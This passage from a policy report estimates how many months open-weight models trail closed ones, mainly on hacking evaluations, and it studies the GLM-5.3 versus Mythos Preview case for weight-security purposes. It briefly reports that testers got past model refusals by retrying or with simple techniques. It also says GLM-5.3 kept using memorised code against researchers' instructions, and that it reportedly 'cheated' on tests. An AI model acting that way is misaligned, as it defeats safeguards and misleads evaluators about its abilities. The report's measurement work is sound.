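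Some held-out test questions have also reached closed developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. To test closed models, ARC-AGI's testers have to send its questions to the developers' servers. If this raised closed models' scores, those models reached each score threshold earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag is longer than the real one.

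The public lags probably err the other way. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, the team added scores for five open models by hand from public or self-reported sources, and every open crossing on that test comes from one of those five. If those scores are generous, they make the public lag look shorter than it is. The ratio between the two groups could therefore be too large, because the held-out lags may be too long and the public lags too short.

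However, keeping a test secret only stops developers from training on its exact questions. They can still train on the same kind of task, and they mostly train on tasks whose answers a program can check, which are also the easiest tasks to turn into tests. The large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from paying businesses. The LessWrong team therefore suspects that the lag on real work is longer than on any benchmark, including held-out ones, though they call this speculation.

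### PortBench and the furniture test

A test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) removes the hosting problem, because CAISI downloaded the open weights and ran them on its own servers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that it had set the model up properly. The test is called PortBench, and CAISI has not published its tasks. A model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language, and its score is the percentage of hidden checks that the new version passes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these results in per cent, next to scores on public tests:

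| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out, software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SMT 2025 (public, mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

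GLM-5.2 looks like a frontier model on the three science and mathematics tests, where it beats Opus 4.8 each time, but on PortBench it passes about half as many checks as GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview.

The near-equal scores don't prove that Z.ai trained towards the public tests. Every model in the table gets at least 95% in mathematics, so those tests are too easy to separate the models. SWE-Bench Verified is a fairer comparison with PortBench, because both test software work and its scores are a little further from 100%. Differences shrink as scores approach 100%, so it helps to compare odds, meaning the share passed divided by the share failed. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, as one would expect if the public test overstated GLM-5.2's ability. But Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Either Opus 4.8 had gained about as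 much from the public test as GLM-5.2 had, or PortBench happens to suit GPT-5.5, and one held-out test isn't enough to tell which.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on its uncontaminated software test, which must be PortBench. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, so the lag on PortBench was at least about four months, and GLM-5.2 had not closed it. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. Across all its capability tests, public and held-out, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months earlier.

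The lag was about seven months on Epoch AI's furniture test, which is a very different kind of task. In an early version, Epoch AI laid out the labelled pieces of an IKEA kit, gave AI models the manual and asked in which step each piece first appears. The later version uses 60 photos from three builds. Epoch AI reports that the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about 5 points a month. With only 60 photos, luck can easily move a score by 6 points, so the seven months could be off by a month or more. The test covers a narrow skill, but developers are unlikely to have practised much on half-built furniture, and the result lies between the public and held-out ranges of the LessWrong study.

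### Whether a benchmark measures only its own period

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue against measuring the lag over several years with one set of tests. They say that a benchmark is designed to tell apart the models of its day and becomes useless once developers have raised their scores on it. They divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and use separate tests for each. They find that in each period, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the period's first closed model.

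Many tests distinguish models well only for a limited period. The mathematics scores in CAISI's table no longer separate the models, and the index that yaroslavvb used is noisy for models from 2023. But WeirdML separated GPT-4, o1-preview and o3 on the same tasks, so a hard enough test can stay useful for longer. Measuring the lag one capability level at a time also reduces the problem, because each test then counts only while models are still improving on it.

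The halving is harder to accept as a fact about the lag. Three periods give only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues say that they chose the tests by "personal taste and popularity". More importantly, the first closed model of a period is soon overtaken by other closed models. In the first period they compare Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when Llama 2 came out. On WeirdML, open models took over a year to match GPT-4. Open developers may well be getting faster at copying each new method while the closed frontier moves further ahead. In that case, both the halving and the LessWrong team's finding that the lag has grown since January 2025 could be true.

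Their account of the cycle seems more useful for thinking about theft. If a closed developer's lead is largest just after it finds a new method, and shrinks as others work out how it was done, then a thief gains most by stealing early in the cycle. An average lag would understate what security protects at that point.

Together, these tests support a lag of about six to ten months on tasks that developers can't easily train towards, for open models released up to the summer of 2026. The upper end comes from the LessWrong study. The lower end allows a couple of months for bad hosting, uneven testing and leaks to the closed side, though nobody has measured that correction. It is also low enough to include the seven-month lag on the furniture test. The four to six months from public tests look too short for such tasks, though probably by less than a factor of two.

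## Lags measured on dangerous capabilities

Weight security is meant mainly to keep a few dangerous abilities from spreading, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and a model's general score predicts these poorly. On most hacking tests, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, no longer than the lag on other held-out tests and perhaps shorter. But on the hardest hacking tasks, the leading closed models of July 2026 succeeded about half the time, while the best open-weight models failed every time.

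### AISI's two kinds of hacking test

For its July 2026 study, AISI picked two open models that might be the best at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It compared them with closed models on two kinds of test.

One kind is the narrow task, which calls for a single skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). AISI has 96 of these and used 70, so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It grades them by the person who could typically solve them:

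| Level | Experience in security | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compared the average success rates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, gives the lag as 4.3 months. AISI found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But according to Import AI, V4 Pro was between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was more than eight months older than V4 Pro. AISI's five-month figure therefore measures the lag from the better of those two closed models, as most counts do.

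GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels. The tie on expert tasks is weak evidence because there were only eight, so one task can move the average by up to 12.5 points. But AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's main example, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which left it about level with Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet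 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't led in hacking even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was at least seven months. The headline lag of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, which is the model that matters to a thief, who can download whichever open model is best.

AISI puts less weight on the range result because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because the next step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain such a long job. Better software around the model might fix the second problem. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

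AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The lag on hacking therefore seems to have shrunk, at a time when the LessWrong study of held-out tests found lags growing. However, the two ranges overlap from six to seven months, and the newer one is based on two models.

### What the runs cost

At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI also compared the cost of narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. (AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so real costs may differ.)

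Someone could therefore run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. That would make up for a low success rate if nobody noticed the failures, as on AISI's range, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a company that watches its network, each failed attempt could give the attacker away. Cheap runs also don't help with a task that the model never completes.

The prices also overstate how much a thief would save by using a public model instead of stolen weights, because the thief would pay for computing power but not for the closed developer's profit.

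### CAISI's scale and two other estimates

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month as AISI and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. That implies a four-month lag in hacking, two months shorter than the lag CAISI found in overall ability.

CAISI estimates these levels with item response theory, a method from human exams that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. Under this method, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results of all the models on all the tasks.

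The raw scores show how far the closed frontier had moved since February. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and CTF-Archive is a set of difficult puzzles from a hacking course platform. These are CAISI's results in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
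| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

Two other estimates are a little longer than four months. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of another issue of Clark's newsletter, describes a study that rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take professionals 3.2 hours, and GLM-5, Z.ai's predecessor to GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind.

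The most recent estimate uses the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index of hacking capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models and finds that it matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had announced the model in August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. If Lee and Barry counted back from October, the lag at release was about two months shorter. Either way, the narrowing that AISI saw up to the summer hasn't clearly continued.

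### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the model that covers ExploitBench and The Last Ones (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a flawed version of V8 along with the official fix and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible milestones, and the score is the percentage reached across all 41 vulnerabilities, so partial progress counts. Arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, gives an attacker the ability to hijack the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores:

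| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and still far from the leaders. ExploitBench is a public test, so if Moonshot had trained towards it, the true difference would be even larger. (The Decoder suggests distillation as an explanation, since closed models' services block advanced hacking and K3 would have had few such answers to learn from.)

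Bad luck could explain part of the gap between zero successes out of 41 and the leading models' 49%, but not all of it. If the 41 vulnerabilities are a fair sample, a model that normally succeeds more than 7% of the time would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing on all of them.

The network attack result is less clear-cut. K3 completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Ten runs are too few to measure such rates well. If K3 and the model with six successes were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. K3's one success was still the first by an open model in these tests, and UK AISI / CAISI conclude from it that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access.

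Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. On a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks. K3 also made progress on a harder set, FrontierCyber, but had no verified solutions.

CAISI's earlier tests allow a rough estimate of K3's lag in months, which the joint assessment doesn't give. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched with Opus 4.6, a model from February. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 25 points below the 57.2% of Mythos Preview, a model from April. So the closed frontier probably passed K3's level between February and April, which makes the lag at release roughly three to five and a half months. The two sets of tests aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24.4% in the other, but a 3-point discrepancy is too small to change the order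 of K3 and Mythos Preview. The estimate uses only one benchmark, because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited what the institutes could run.

K3 was therefore perhaps four months behind, but it could not do something the leading models did for half the vulnerabilities.

### Why a few months can separate failure from success

Part of the explanation is that the two comparisons use different closed models. The lag comes from comparing K3 with closed models from early 2026, while the 20 successes were achieved by the best closed models of July. Between those dates, closed models began improving much faster at hacking, which widens the score gap even if the lag stays the same.

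In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). At that rate, closed frontier models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, so the gap is larger than these factors for a lag that includes April 2026.

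The rest of the explanation is that the same gain in ability raises success rates more on some tasks than on others. CAISI scales its ability scores so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. Suppose a stolen model is 400 points better than the best public one. On an easy task that the stolen model solves 99% of the time, the public model succeeds 91% of the time, but on a harder task that the stolen model solves half the time, the public model succeeds only 9% of the time. An average over many easy tasks and a few hard ones therefore greatly understates the gap on tasks that the better model has only just learned to do.

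Small differences in reliability at each step have a larger effect in long attacks, because one failure can end the run. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and a model had only one try at each, a model with a 93% chance of passing each step would finish about one run in ten, and a model with a 99% chance would finish about seven in ten. These rates are close to the results of K3 and the best closed model, respectively. Real runs differ somewhat, because some steps are harder than others and models tend to stall at the harder ones.

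The same thing happens between closed models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates on AISI's expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. Both came out in April 2026, so models of nearly the same age can differ by about 23 points on hard tasks.

Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI built to be much harder than its earlier ones, is an even sharper example. It imitates the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive research, and nobody planted an attack path in it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, never solved it. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

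That result calls for some caution because the network had automatic protection but no defenders, some standard Windows defences were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. These conditions don't explain why one model failed every time and its successor didn't. AISI has reported results only for OpenAI's models, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models. So the open-weight lag on Zero Energy has started, but nobody knows how long it will last.

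On tasks that the public model can mostly do already, the difference is much smaller. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, describes tests in which the company Vals had models carry out multi-step attacks on imitation company networks. A DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks across two tests, while OpenAI's Daybreak completed 81%. Daybreak is the most advanced hacking model OpenAI offers, and only trusted partners can use it. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. For attacks like these, a thief would gain little by stealing the closed model.

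A single ability score can't represent both results. Item response theory with one number per model assumes that a stronger model's odds of success are better by the same factor on every task, which rules out an open model that is close behind on ordinary hacking but far behind on the hardest exploits. For weight security, the relevant lag is the one on the task a particular thief wants to do. Someone who wanted to break into small, badly defended networks could have used K3 as soon as its weights were out, but on these results, anyone who needed arbitrary code execution in a modern browser had no public substitute in July 2026.

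### Safeguards in the tests

The American and joint tests ran the closed models without their filters and other system-level safeguards. This is the right comparison for theft, because a thief who copied the weights wouldn't get those safeguards. CAISI left refusal training in place, though a thief could often undo it.

Ordinary customers of a closed model get much less help with hacking than these scores imply. With its safeguards in place, Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, couldn't finish its hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that lacked one. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks,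 but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

An attacker who hasn't stolen any weights may therefore get more help from an open-weight model than from a closed one that is six months ahead. But if the closed developers' filters worked badly, attackers could use the service and would have less reason to steal the weights.

### The evidence on biology

Much less is known about the lag in biology. The main evidence is SaferAI's evaluation, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. "A few months" is vague, and it isn't clear what date it is counted from. Both closed models were about two months old when GLM-5.2 came out, so if GLM-5.2 matched a model released a few months before them, the lag as this report defines it would be about two months longer than SaferAI's estimate.

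CAISI also tested biology, but only the models' safeguards. It asked sensitive biological questions and recorded how often the models answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the results don't show how useful they would be.

General science scores give an indirect hint about dangerous capabilities. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% in CAISI's testing, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5, 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so only the gap with Mythos Preview is much larger than chance would produce. A lack of scientific knowledge therefore probably wouldn't hold GLM-5.2 back much.

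Olympiad problems differ greatly from laboratory work, however, and a better model may matter more for practical help. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best systems are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That figure compares AI with people, but a similar test of open and closed models would show whether the lag in practical biology is closer to the small differences on FrontierScience or to the large ones on ExploitBench.

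## An observed case: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview on some tests. This case at least partly shows what defenders did with the time between the two and how fully GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, which an average lag can't show.

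### From restricted release to free download

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, dozens of organisations took part, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried more about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack, and to join those into a complete attack, than about its ability to find flaws.

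By June, Anthropic had two versions of a successor to Mythos Preview. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Mythos 5 went first to Glasswing partners, while the public got Fable 5, which has extra filters against misuse. From then on, restricting access mainly kept outsiders from using such a model without those filters.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and made it available through its own service, but held back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners during that time. The weights probably came out on or close to 28 August, as the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also places the launch in August.

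| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 4.2 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai releases the weights | 4.7 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 5.4 |
| 29 September | Anthropic writes that models like Mythos Preview have arrived | 5.7 |

The two weeks delayed unrestricted use of GLM-5.3 but could do little to limit it afterwards. Baptista and Chen, in a news report on the launch, write that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring don't come with a downloaded copy, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. The refusal training didn't hold up well. In *GLM-5.3 and the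 spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards most of the time with simple techniques, which they say failed against Claude models with safeguards in place.

### How close the match was

Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.3 at launch. Anthropic, CAISI and the security company Irregular tested the model in the following weeks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) and *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) report Anthropic's figures. The Straits Times summarises the findings of CAISI and Irregular.

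| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (self-reported) | CyberGym, finding known flaws | 84.5% | GLM-5.2: 77.2% |
| Z.ai (self-reported) | ExploitBench, average progress towards an exploit | 54.4% | GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Internal test of taking control of programs | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
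| CAISI | Overall hacking ability | Best open-weight model so far | About four months behind leading US models |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on tests that were not identical |

Z.ai's ExploitBench score is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, though the two may have set up the test differently. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is independent of Z.ai, reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai made this improvement in two months. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that both versions use the same base model, so the gain came from further training.

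Anthropic's ExploitBench result is the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview, and the two models' scores are very close. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference of six or more successes over half the time. The data would also fit a real gap of several percentage points. The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the test's 41 vulnerabilities, and repeated attempts at the same vulnerability are not independent, which makes the comparison less precise.

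On the internal test, the gap between 4% and 6% of about a hundred tasks is too small to be evidence of a difference. The scores of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were all zero, are more informative. One zero could be bad luck, but four suggest that GLM-5.3 had a new ability. K3 had also achieved no code execution in the joint British and American tests in July, so an attacker who needed a working exploit for Chrome's V8 engine probably had no public substitute for a closed model until GLM-5.3.

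Irregular's results show a less complete match. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three multi-stage attacks at least once each, moving between machines in simulated networks and repairing its own scripts. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models began to show a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and continued it through 2026, a range too wide to give a lag in months. KrASIA reports that Z.ai also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

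Even at finding flaws, GLM-5.3 may be less skilled than it looks. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, code it remembered from training had helped. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing what changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was in the original. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers forbade it. Closed models have used memorised code too, so this weakens claims about absolute ability more than comparisons between models.

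Z.ai and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the result. Z.ai gains from looking close to the best American models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, is considering a stock market listing and has been calling for AI regulation, as Tom's Hardware points out, so it gains if people see open-weight rivals as dangerous. It also gains something from the opposite finding, since customers have less reason to buy Mythos Preview if a free model nearly matches it. Anthropic chose the tests, including a benchmark that outsiders can't inspect, and ran both models. CAISI has no product to sell, and its finding of a four-month lag makes it less likely that Anthropic greatly exaggerated the match.

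The evidence therefore indicates that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits for individual programs, but it doesn't establish this for complete attacks on networks. GLM-5.3 also didn't match the closed frontier of August, since the leading American models had averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in July, well above either model.

### Why the lag can be five months or six to seven

The public could download GLM-5.3 about 4.7 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, published in October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. There are two plausible ways to reconcile these figures.

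First, Epoch AI may have estimated the lag as of 16 October, when it published the estimate, rather than at release. Six to seven months before 16 October is mid-March to mid-April, which includes 7 April, so in that case the estimate would also put GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview's level.

Second, GLM-5.3 may be somewhat below Mythos Preview on the index. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, which left a wide gap between it and the closed models of February. If GLM-5.3 falls in that gap, its lag depends on whether one counts from the model above it or from a model below it. Its weights came out 4.7 months after Mythos Preview was announced, but 6.7 months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models that would be below it, on 5 February.

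For someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April, the first explanation means that the advantage over the public was essentially gone by September. The second means that some of it remained. Anthropic's near tie favours the first for exploit development, but Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, and GLM-5.3 could be level on one and behind on others. (Mythos Preview wasn't a fixed target either. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that AISI saw improvement between versions of the same model.)

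CAISI's figure of about four months is consistent with GLM-5.3 nearly matching Mythos Preview, since four months before the end of August is late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both out. CAISI had found the same lag for GLM-5.2, so by its measure open models kept pace with the closed frontier through one of its largest jumps.

In April 2026, there was good reason to expect that open models wouldn't match Mythos Preview until 2027. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, so ordinary progress would have reached its level in about November 2026, and open models four to seven months behind would have reached it between March and June 2027. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview in August, it was at least six months early.

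### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own count, Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A discovery protects people only once maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it, so the important number is how many of those flaws remained in running systems at the end of August, which the count of discoveries doesn't show.

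Z.ai's search for flaws suggests that the backlog could be large. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and that only 53 of them, about 2%, were public when it announced the model. Most of the rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Some may already have been fixed, since a project can repair a flaw before anyone announces it. Glasswing's partners also had several months to work through theirs. But if a third of Glasswing's discoveries were still unfixed at the end of August, more than 3,000 flaws would remain in important software.

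The restriction also can't take credit for every flaw that maintainers did fix. The partners would have found many of the same flaws with an unrestricted Mythos Preview, and what they gained was the chance to find them first. They could have found some without it at all. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many such bugs without the advanced models, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests by June. (Aisle sells a competing service.)

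Defenders outside the group didn't get the same head start. Z.ai argued at the launch that advanced defensive tools should also be available to open-source developers and small security teams. Z.ai had a product to promote, but Axios reports an example that supports its argument. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

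Another criticism is that the restriction guarded against the wrong attacks. The blogger joshuasaxe181906 argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2, released in June, was already good enough to change ordinary cybercrime. In his view, no single task holds most criminals back, so a private assistant that helps with many tasks would benefit them even if it can't build the hardest exploits. If he is right, the time to prepare for such attacks ran out in June, and Glasswing's remaining months protected only against attacks that need Mythos Preview's particular skill. The test results fit this distinction fairly well, since GLM-5.2 was much closer to the frontier on narrow tasks than on the hardest exploits.

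### Fixes that reveal the flaw

Publishing a security fix can help attackers once they can download a model that builds exploits. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix when its developers add it to the public code, which may be before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack browsers that haven't been updated. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each to build and need only one click from the victim.

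This makes a fix that reached users before the end of August more valuable than the same fix a month later. GLM-5.3's weights were still private then, whereas an attacker with the weights could use the later fix to work out where the flaw was. So the value of the interval depends heavily on how many fixes had reached users by the end of August, and a large number of flaws found but not fixed looks less reassuring.

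People who install updates late are exposed for longer. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. Such an attack might cost little. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention. These laboratory results don't measure how often criminals do the same, but attackers who could never have stolen weights from Anthropic can afford $1,000 per browser exploit.

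### What the case can say about theft

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of Mythos Preview's weights, so the case gives only an untested estimate of the protected margin. A thief who copied the model on the day it was announced would have been ahead of the public for about 4.7 months in exploit development, and probably longer in any skill where GLM-5.3 fell short.

Weight security and restricted access both had to work for defenders to get this time. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, its filters would have been the only barrier to misuse. If a thief had published the weights in May, Glasswing would have had a month, however carefully Anthropic chose its partners. Since neither happened, the case can't show how much each measure contributed, how likely a theft would have been with weaker security, or whether the thief would have published the weights. A spy agency might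 have kept them secret, in which case most attackers would still have had to wait for GLM-5.3.

The interval between these two models may not be typical. People noticed this pair because an open-weight model caught up, and leads that no open-weight model has closed yet, like GPT-6 Astra's on AISI's hardest cyber range, may last longer. Z.ai also chose to train GLM-5.3 on finding vulnerabilities, and another developer might have focused on something else.

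The case also does not show how long Z.ai would have needed if it had been able to get the weights of Mythos Preview or use the model as a customer.

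## Why open models keep pace, and whether security affects the lag

Every lag reported so far was observed while closed developers guarded their weights about as well as they do today. Better or worse security might change the lag, depending on how open-weight developers keep up. They may work out the methods for themselves, train on the outputs of closed models, or benefit from leaks.

| How open-weight developers keep up | Effect of better weight security | Effect of tighter access to closed models | What one would expect to see |
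|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reproduction | None | None | The lag depends on computing power, talent and time |
| Learning from outputs | None | Lag grows | Open models are weak at skills that closed services block |
| Leaked weights | Lag grows | None | Open models sometimes match closed ones almost at once, even unreleased ones |
| Leaked methods | Little, unless the security also covers research | None | Open developers use techniques that closed developers never published |

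A developer can do all of these at once, so the evidence can at best show how much each one contributes.

### A tenth of the computing power

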